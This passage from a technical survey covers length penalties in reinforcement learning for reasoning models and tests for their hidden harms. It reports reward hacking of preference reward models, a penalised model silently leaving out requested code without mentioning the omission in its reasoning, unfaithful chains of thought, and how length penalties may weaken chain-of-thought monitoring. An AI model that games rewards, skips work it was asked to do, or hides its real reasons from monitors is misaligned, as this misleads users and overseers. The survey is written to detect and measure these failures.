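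The record can only fall, so if a lucky guess sets it, every sound solution more than about 1.5 times as long earns 0.30 from then on. Bian and colleagues, whose reward uses a similar record, saw accuracy drop sharply when long correct answers earned 0.3.

Huang and colleagues trained each model five times through 2,000 problems, so each record had few chances to fall. They also trained a control with the length term removed. Average results on three mathematics benchmarks were:

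| Starting model | Before training | Control, no length term | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.1% (7,710 tokens) | 66.0% (5,674) | 62.2% (3,937) |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.8% (4,764 tokens) | 71.6% (4,355) | 66.3% (3,205) |

The model trained with HAPO used 49% fewer tokens than the starting DeepSeek model and was about two points less accurate. Compared with the control, which was trained without the length term, it used only 31% fewer tokens and was almost four points less accurate. On AIME 2024, the DeepScaleR model scored 31.2% with HAPO and 40.1% without the length term.

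### Setting a target and letting the coefficient move

A penalty coefficient is hard to choose because its units mean little outside the reward formula. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, ask the developer for a target average length T and let training find the coefficient. They use the Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. It puts a price, λ, on exceeding the limit, and adjusts that price as training proceeds. The reward for one answer is

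R = clip(r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1), −1, 1)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. After each policy update, the price changes to

λ_new = clip(λ + a × (mean length / T − 1), 0, 1)

where a is the step size. If answers exceed the target on average, λ rises. If they are shorter, it falls.

The maximum in the reward formula stops the model from earning a bonus for answers below the target. Clipping also means that the penalty can lower the reward only for correct answers, since wrong ones already earn −1.

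For their smaller model, Li and colleagues set T to about 4,000 tokens, the initial λ to 0.1 and a to 0.005. With these settings and invented average lengths, three updates look like this:

| Update | Mean length | Mean length / T − 1 | New λ | Reward for a correct 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.10000 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 9,000 | +1.25 | 0.10625 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 6,000 | +0.50 | 0.10875 | 0.837 |
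| 3 | 3,000 | −0.25 | 0.10750 | 0.839 |

The penalty weight λ changes slowly, so it can stay high for many steps after answers have become short enough. In the actual run, λ peaked at around step 150 and approached zero by about step 450. Average answer length on the training problems fell from about 9,000 tokens to near 2,000, half the target. Group normalisation may have contributed to the overshoot, because it largely cancels λ in groups where every answer is correct but some are over the target.

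They compared the method with a constant λ on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and target | Before training | Constant λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

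Adapting λ helped in the first two settings and made almost no difference in the third. The abstracts of the preprint and the 2026 published version both give a 60% reduction in length, but only the smaller model achieved that. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed λ per setting, so these results do not establish that an adaptive λ works better than a well-tuned fixed one.

The target is itself a hand-set proxy. Lowering it from 12,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced the larger model's accuracy by 4.5 points. Nothing in the update rule would have prevented this, because λ keeps rising towards its maximum as long as answers exceed the target, whatever happens to accuracy.

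Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, reverse the roles by minimising length while keeping accuracy close to that of a frozen copy of the starting model. At each step, both models answer the same problems. If the trained model's accuracy is below the copy's by more than a small tolerance, the update aims only to improve accuracy. Otherwise, it aims only to shorten answers. For example, if the tolerance is two points and the copy scores 80%, a score of 77% would lead to an accuracy update and a score of 79% to a length update. A second stage then improves accuracy while keeping the average length close to what the first stage reached.

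This constraint is closer to what most developers want, because it directly limits the loss of accuracy. But the length updates don't reward correctness, so they also favour short wrong answers until the accuracy check detects a drop. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 84.8% to 85.4% and shortened its answers by 27%. A 4-billion-parameter model used 45% fewer tokens but lost 2.8 points across the benchmarks, so the check did not fully protect accuracy on test problems.

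Wu and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian version. It scored 82.3%, compared with 84.5% for the first stage of their method run for the same number of steps. Its answers were only slightly shorter. They report that a poorly tuned multiplier can oscillate or make training too cautious. The comparison depends on how carefully they tuned the Lagrangian version.

Constrained training is older than reasoning models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and looked for the threshold on each one above which higher scores went with worse text. They then used Lagrange multipliers to keep training from pushing the scores past those thresholds. Finding the thresholds required a separate measure of quality, much as a developer needs held-out accuracy to choose a good length target.

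### Repairing the optimiser and using a plain cutoff

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that developers have put too much effort into the shape of the penalty. Their own is as simple as possible: an answer longer than 4,000 tokens earns zero, even if it would have been correct. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to three faults in the optimisation:

1. **Noisy advantages.** A cutoff turns many potentially correct answers into zeros. As the limit fell from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases GRPO's estimates, so they subtract the group's mean but normalise over the whole batch.
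2. **Loss of variety.** GRPO ignores updates to tokens whose probability has already changed by more than a set ratio. Only about 1% of tokens were affected, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit on this ratio lets training reinforce them and keeps the model's output varied.
3. **Too few useful prompts.** At the start, nearly half of all prompts had 16 rollouts with zero reward, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, almost 40% had 16 correct rollouts. The repair is to drop both kinds of group and sample replacements, as DAPO does.

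Liu and colleagues attribute the third fault to overfitting on easy prompts. With a 0-or-1 reward, however, a group of identical rewards produces no update, so the harm must be indirect, possibly because fewer prompts are left to learn from. A run without this repair settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

After 450 steps with all three repairs, the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers were 69% shorter on average, at 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy was slightly higher on all five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, its answers shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 55.6%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 77% shorter, and its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

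The best evidence for their argument is a comparison of several published penalties under the same repaired algorithm. The penalties gave different trade-offs between accuracy and length, but none clearly beat the plain cutoff. The cutoff also reduces the compute needed for training, since generation can stop as soon as an answer reaches the limit. Some penalties are still unsafe even with separate normalisation. The same team's later work on GDPO found that an unconditional bonus for short answers hurt accuracy under that setup.

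Like any reward that falls to zero for long answers, the cutoff gives the model no incentive to solve a problem that always needs more than 4,000 tokens. Dropping groups in which every answer scores zero stops such problems from distorting training, but the model then learns nothing from them unless it finds a solution within the limit.

The training data also matters. When Liu and colleagues applied the recipe to a stronger eight-billion-parameter model with a limit of 6,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspect the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling these by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and wrote 46% less text than the original.

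A variant lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on prompts that the model solves more than half the time. It saved a further 15% of tokens on the smaller DeepSeek model and 10% on the larger one, but the larger model's AIME score fell by 1.7 points.

### Shortening answers without a penalty

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training on correctness alone can favour short answers if the problems are suitable. Their main analysis concerns PPO, which estimates an advantage for each token. A decay factor d, usually 0.95, makes the final reward count less for tokens further from the end. For an answer of T tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to

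−R / (T(1 − d))

where R is the final reward minus the value that the algorithm predicted just before it, and has the same sign as the reward. Training tries to make the loss as low as possible. With R = 1 and d = 0.95, a correct answer has a loss of −0.020 at 1,000 tokens and −0.005 at 4,000, so the shorter one is better. With R = −1, a wrong answer has a loss of +0.020 at 1,000 tokens and +0.005 at 4,000, so the longer one is better.

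If this is right, the choice of problems determines whether answers get longer or shorter. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and the loss fell as answers grew longer. They therefore propose training in two phases, first on hard problems to improve reasoning and then on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, to shorten its answers. They report that a very small set of problems is enough for the second phase and that accuracy holds or improves.

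The argument has several conditions:

- The decay factor must be below 1. At d = 1, the main term no longer depends on length, and errors in the predicted values add up over the whole answer.
- Wrong answers must earn a negative reward.
- The model must solve the problems some of the time.
- The algorithm must average the loss over each answer's length. Dividing by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does, removes the 1/T factor.

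The derivation compares the loss of answers with different lengths, but training changes token probabilities rather than length directly, and the effect on length depends on which tokens change. The formula therefore suggests which way length will move but does not guarantee it.

Fatemi and colleagues expect a similar but unreliable tendency in GRPO. The pressure stops once the model solves every rollout for a prompt. On unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty still acts, and in their experiment it made the shortest answers collapse.

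Results from other GRPO experiments are mixed. Huang and colleagues' control without a length term shortened answers by 26% and raised accuracy by two points, but in the GR3 experiments plain GRPO lengthened answers to MATH-500 problems. A developer can't assume that answers will get shorter without a penalty, but a run that rewards only correctness will show how much shortening a penalty still has to achieve.

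### Finding new flaws during training

Training on human preferences needs a different remedy, because the reward model's flaws are unknown in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search for these flaws while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, has four steps:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
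2. If it finds the same habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description. The method adds at most one new penalty per round and rejects duplicates.
3. A smaller language model checks every new rollout against all active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
4. A penalty expires when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task:

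| Task | Reward model alone: best, final | With evolving penalties: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while benchmark results declined. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A developer would hardly have thought to penalize these habits before training. Retraining the reward model on the habits after they were discovered did not prevent hacking either.

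The model can game these penalties too. It could replace "Okay" with a synonym, or learn wording that the checking model fails to recognise. It could also keep a penalised habit if the habit raises the reward model's score by more than the 0.5 penalty. Baldo and colleagues used 0.5 for both tasks, although the reward models' scores averaged about 1 in one task and 12 in the other.

The main defence is to keep searching, so that if a synonym becomes common, the larger model can detect it and write another penalty. This works only for habits that the model identifies as undesirable and that appear in a sample of 32 answers. An old habit can also return after its penalty expires and spread until the search finds it again. The higher benchmark scores suggest that the defence worked reasonably well over 200 steps, but both scores ended below their best, so a developer should keep checking quality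 with a measure not used in training.

### Choosing a remedy

For tasks with a reliable checker, it makes sense to run a correctness-only control first, then repair the normalisation, and then try a cutoff or a bounded penalty on correct answers. An adaptive method is worth its extra settings if easy and hard problems still need different treatment after these simpler changes. The last column lists the tests described here, most of which come from the people who proposed the method.

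| Remedy | What it addresses | What the developer must still choose | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | One coefficient for easy and hard prompts | Coefficient and normalisation | Xiang and colleagues |
| Lazy penalty | Length pressure that disrupts learning | Length tolerance and accuracy margin | Yuan and colleagues |
| HAPO | Bonuses for answers that are short only by comparison with a long group | Weight of the length term and minimum reward for correct answers | Huang and colleagues |
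| LEASH | A coefficient that is hard to set by hand | Target length, initial price and step size | Li and colleagues; Wu and colleagues tested another Lagrangian method |
| Constraint-rectified training | Length targets that ignore accuracy | Accuracy tolerance and length tolerance for the second stage | Wu and colleagues |
| DLER | Accuracy lost through faulty optimisation | Cutoff, clipping limit and training problems | Liu and colleagues |
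| No length penalty | Side effects of a length term | Problem difficulty, algorithm and decay factor | Fatemi and colleagues; Huang and colleagues and Arora and Zanette ran controls |
| Evolving penalties | Unknown flaws in a reward model | Size of each penalty, search frequency and the two checking models | Baldo and colleagues |

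## Testing for harm that benchmark accuracy misses

After training with a length penalty, a model can keep its score on a mathematics benchmark and still get worse in other ways. It may take shortcuts on other tasks, leave out text the user asked for, or stop saying in its reasoning what determined its answer. Benchmarks that mark only the final answer don't detect these problems. A developer can start with the easiest checks, which use data the training run already produces.

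### Log each reward term separately

The total reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the reward is correctness − 0.2 × L / 4,000, where L is the length in tokens, and a run produces these invented averages:

| Step | Accuracy | Mean length | Length term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 3,000 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 81% | 2,000 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 77% | 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.72 |

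Between steps 200 and 400, the model loses four points of accuracy, but the total reward goes up. Someone who watches only the total would keep training. Plotting each reward term separately shows the drop in accuracy immediately, and the correctness curve should come from held-out problems as well as the training batches.

With GRPO, the developer should also log how many groups are entirely correct and how many are entirely wrong. Only the length term varies within those groups, so if their share grows, more of the training signal comes from length even though its coefficient has not changed.

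### Split answer lengths by correctness

Average response length can fall even as wrong answers get longer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with correct answers of 1,500 tokens and wrong ones of 2,000. If correct answers shrink to 1,000 tokens and wrong ones grow to 4,000, the average falls from 1,550 to 1,300, and the run looks successful. He et al. saw wrong answers lengthen in this way under a penalty on every token.

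If wrong answers to hard problems instead become very short, that is also a warning sign, because the model has probably stopped working through the problems.

These two averages can shift for a harmless reason. When a model starts to solve harder problems, its long answers to them move from the wrong group to the correct one and raise the average length of correct answers, even if its answers to the old problems got no longer. Tracking a fixed set of problems that the model solved at the start avoids this confusion.

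The longest answers need a separate curve, such as the length that only 1% of answers exceed, and so does the share of answers that hit the length cap. In NVIDIA's GRPO run with a binary length reward, for example, the longest answers grew sharply late in training.

### Repeat the run and continue past its peak

Two runs with identical settings can look alike for a long time before they separate. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the two correct-only runs separated only after step 400. A developer who had stopped at step 400, or trained only the better run, would have seen nothing wrong.

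Small gains are just as unreliable. Arora and Zanette first reported results without error bars. With α = 0.05, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 56.0% on AIME 2024, slightly above its 55.7% before training. When they later trained with three seeds, the same setting averaged 51.8%, below both the 56.3% before training and the 54.1% after training with no penalty.

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint adds another error. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. The developer should score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh samples. The developer should also continue training well beyond that checkpoint, because if performance declines steeply soon afterwards, a slightly different run might already have collapsed by then.

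### Train a control without the penalty

The control is the same run with the penalty coefficient set to zero, as in a coefficient sweep. Arora and Zanette's three-seed results for their 1.5-billion-parameter model show how misleading a comparison with the model before training can be:

| Benchmark | Before training | No penalty | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.7% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 73.0% |
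| MATH-500 | 83.3% | 84.0% | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.0% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 47.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 44.5% |
| Logical Deduction (puzzles) | 45.0% | 39.0% | 31.4% | 24.1% |

On GSM8K, the model trained with α = 0.2 scored about one point below the original model but 7.5 points below the control, which was trained without a penalty. Training without the penalty had raised accuracy, and the penalty cancelled that gain, so comparing only with the original model understates the harm. On Logical Deduction, the same comparison overstates it. The penalised model scored about 14 points below the original, but accuracy also fell in the control, so the penalty may account for only about half of the loss.

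The control also shows how much of the shortening comes from the penalty. Without a penalty, the seven-billion-parameter model's answers still became 17% shorter on MATH-500 and 11% shorter on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette later traced this effect to their training library, which divided the loss by answer length. After they corrected this, answers became 2% longer on MATH-500 and 8% longer on AIME, but still became 12% shorter on GSM8K.

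### Test tasks unlike the training data

Arora and Zanette trained only on mathematics, and AIME 2024 scores would have been a poor guide to performance on other tasks. With α = 0.2, the smaller model scored higher on AIME than the control, but its score on Logical Deduction fell by almost eight points. Its answers to those puzzles shrank from 6,212 tokens to 2,715. The puzzle result is noisy, since the three control runs had a spread of ±9.2 points, but the score dropped further at α = 0.4, which is consistent with a real decline. The seven-billion-parameter model's score fell much less, from 82.2% to 80.3% at α = 0.2.

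In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects that ordinary benchmarks would not measure. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model and examined some of the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. In their own runs they did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and they saw no collapse. Accuracy on AIME 2025 appeared to hold, but they sampled only one answer to each of the 30 problems at each checkpoint, which is too few to detect a loss of several points.

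One test was proofreading. The model received a 2,500-token text containing one misspelling, "independant", and had to count the spelling errors. Before training, Qwen3-4B recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps with α = 0.4, its accuracy was 84%. In half of the failures, it considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

The model chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed the model's strategy rather than just shortening the old one. When prompted to think step by step, the model returned to the word-by-word method, so it could still do the task properly but no longer did so by default.

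The evidence for the drop is moderate. Each percentage comes from about 100 attempts, and the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The researchers also compared the penalised model with the original instead of a control trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty, so reinforcement learning itself may have contributed to the drop.

The researchers used a control for 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, and sorted the replies into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. Although the training reward applied only to correct mathematics, the length penalty increased terse refusals in all three models tested, by roughly three to eight percentage points, and reduced refusals with an explanation. Total refusals changed little, and the direction differed between models, so the penalty did not clearly make the models more willing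 to help with fraud. But it made them less helpful to people with legitimate questions, because a terse refusal doesn't tell them why the model refused or what it could do instead.

The penalised model and the control had very similar results in everyday chat. The researchers took 100 single-message prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and had another model check the replies for confident errors, confusion, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. With only 100 prompts, a fault that rose from 10% of replies to 15% could easily go unnoticed.

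The most informative test tasks require a long answer to be done thoroughly, such as proofreading, copying, searching a long document or checking every item in a list. These are the tasks where a model can save the most tokens by doing only part of the work.

### Read the outputs

Reading a model's answers can reveal failures that are hard to see in its benchmark score. The two researchers tested their most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, which had trained for 100 steps with α = 0.4 and another 60 with α = 0.6. They gave it a file of code, asked it to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete working file, and sampled 50 answers per task.

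Accuracy fell significantly on two of the tasks. The researchers read the answers and found that the model usually wrote the new function correctly, but when it copied the class, it often left out everything after the method it had moved.

In both tasks, none of the missing methods needed editing. The researchers therefore reordered the code so that a later method had to call the new function, and the model's performance recovered fully. They describe the failure as a nuanced kind of laziness in which the model still does the essential work.

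This seems too generous. The user asked for the whole file, and anyone who replaced the original with the model's answer would delete working code. The reordering experiment does help explain the failure, because it shows that the model could still write the later methods and omitted them when they only needed to be copied.

The chain of thought did not mention the omission either, and a second model that was asked to detect the missing methods from the chain of thought could not. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have missed this failure, but a short program that compares the method names in the two files would have caught it.

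Some cuts in length are harmless. When asked for 1 + 1, Arora and Zanette's original seven-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page, with digressions on binary numbers, set theory and litres of water. After training with α = 0.4, it answered in three sentences. This kind of cut and the missing methods both appear in the logs as fewer tokens, so they are hard to tell apart without reading the responses.

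A random sample of outputs is a good start, but a developer will find problems faster by also picking out the shortest correct answers, the longest wrong ones, and answers to prompts that the control gets right and the penalised model gets wrong. Reading the two models' answers side by side shows which steps the penalised model leaves out.

### Compare open-ended answers at equal length

Many chat tasks have no correct answer to check, so developers ask a language model to choose between two replies. Such judges tend to favour longer replies, which puts a model trained for brevity at a disadvantage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which models wrote the replies, how much the replies differ in length, and how hard the prompt is. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates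 the win rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring prompt difficulty, that the regression gives a penalised model +0.2 for quality and −0.6 for being shorter than its rival. The predicted win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%. Removing the length effect raises it to σ(0.2), or 55%, so the penalty that seemed to make the model worse now appears to have improved it.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two models, later extended the same idea to formatting, including headings, lists and bold text. But these corrections are valid only if the effect of length is separate from quality. If a reply is shorter because it leaves out a necessary step, the regression may count the judge's dislike as an effect of length and remove it from the score, which would hide the harm that the developer is looking for.

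The raw and corrected win rates are more useful together than alone for testing a length penalty. If they disagree, someone has to read the shorter replies to check whether anything important is missing. Asking the judge about specific faults, as the two researchers did with the WildBench prompts, is less affected by this problem than asking which reply is better.

### Whether the reasoning states what drove the answer

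A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the hint's influence is stated in the chain of thought.

Length penalties have produced conflicting results on this test. The two researchers report that Arora and Zanette found penalised models less faithful. The two researchers found their own penalised models more faithful, and their measure of faithfulness also rose on the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

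Much of the conflict comes from how faithfulness is defined. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The other study used a language model as a judge and counted the reasoning as faithful only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The keyword rule counts "the professor thinks it is C, but I should work it out myself" as faithful, even if the model then chooses C because of the hint. The judge would call that reasoning unfaithful.

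The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option both before and after training:

| Reasoning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the hint as a reason | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but does not rely on it | 40 | 15 |
| Does not mention the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Faithful by keyword | 60% | 45% |
| Faithful by judge | 20% | 30% |

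These numbers are invented, but they show that both research groups could be right about what they measured. The number of answers with an acknowledgment that the hint mattered rises, and so does the number without one.

Putting the hint at the start, middle or end of the prompt also gave quite different rates. The two researchers reproduced Arora and Zanette's keyword results only after trying several positions, with all but one model falling inside the 95% confidence interval. In their own tests, the two researchers mostly put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

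Measured faithfulness can depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, produced the lowest rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, while an earlier study had given it 39%. *Lie to Me* attributes this 36-point gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for counting an answer as faithful. Such differences could hide the effect of a length penalty, so developers should compare their own models under one fixed test rather than rely on published rates.

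The result also depends on where the test looks for an acknowledgement. In the same study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A product that hides the reasoning from users would therefore hide most of these acknowledgements.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also prefers a judge to keywords, because a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. But it argues, against both sides of the dispute, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. If so, a missing mention shows that the account is incomplete but does not prove that its steps are false.

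A faithfulness rate also leaves out how often the model follows the hint. Suppose that before training, 100 answers in 1,000 switch to the hinted option, and 40 of those don't acknowledge the hint. After training, 200 switch and 70 don't acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate has risen from 60% to 65%, but the number of unacknowledged switches has also risen, from 40 to 70. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) avoids this in its arithmetic tests by reporting both how often the reasoning contains the hinted value and how often the model adopts a wrong hint, and developers can do the same.

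The two researchers tested whether faithfulness rose only because the penalty made shorter answers more common, since such answers might already have been more faithful in the original model. They took the original model's faithfulness at each length and calculated what the average would be if its answers had the trained model's lengths. This left about 59% of the rise unexplained for the most heavily penalised model. Even among answers of similar length, the penalised models were more faithful than the original. The researchers looked at several other explanations, including how often the model wrote "wait", and found none convincing.

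They also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked once in a positive form and once in a negative form, because models tend to favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to report using it, even when it was given the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

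Shorter answers therefore do not fully explain the rise, at least for these small models and this kind of question. The rise does not show that length penalties make reasoning more honest in general. The same researchers found that Qwen3-4B left out code with no sign of the omission in its reasoning. They also could not cut answers below about 15% of their original length without losing capability, and a chain of thought that kept shrinking would eventually have no room to mention a hint.

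### Monitorability and reasoning length

Developers care about faithful reasoning partly because they want to detect misconduct by reading it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies this use directly. It defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, in practice another language model, to predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it exploited a flaw in a test. The study includes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments:

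- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solution methods and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used.
- Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as reward hacking.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final answers. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that penalised models became more faithful, because OpenAI varied how much a model reasoned when answering, whereas the two researchers changed the model by training it with a penalty.

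The measures also differ, because a faithfulness rate covers only answers that the hint changed, while a monitor must also avoid false alarms about the rest. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes uses G-mean², which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases but also 40% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. One that flags 80% of real cases and 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not the hint affected its answer, would do well on a keyword test but still be hard to monitor.

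OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties that compress the chain of thought among the ways reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability, since they give a model an incentive to reason less. This is a plausible concern rather than a measured effect.

OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline on average, with some improvement in the early steps. But monitorability dropped on some tasks, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, where the reasoning also became shorter during training. The model didn't need to reason much to answer those questions, and a length penalty would add to the pressure to skip the reasoning.

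A developer who depends on monitoring should therefore measure monitorability before and after adding a penalty, with separate measurements for tasks the model can do with little visible reasoning. This test also needs a control run without the penalty, because OpenAI's runs show that monitorability can change during reinforcement learning for other reasons.

If monitorability does fall, OpenAI suggests two remedies. One is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can be easier to monitor at a similar level of capability. The longer reasoning takes more compute, which would offset some of the savings that motivated the penalty. The other is to ask the model a follow-up question about its answer, such as whether it meaningfully used the hint. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned little.

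The reasoning that the model wrote in response to the follow-up helped the monitor more than the reply alone did. The two researchers scored only the yes-or-no replies in their own follow-up test, so they may have missed some acknowledgements. A follow-up also requires extra computation only for the answers that someone inspects, so a developer can keep most of the savings from shorter reasoning.
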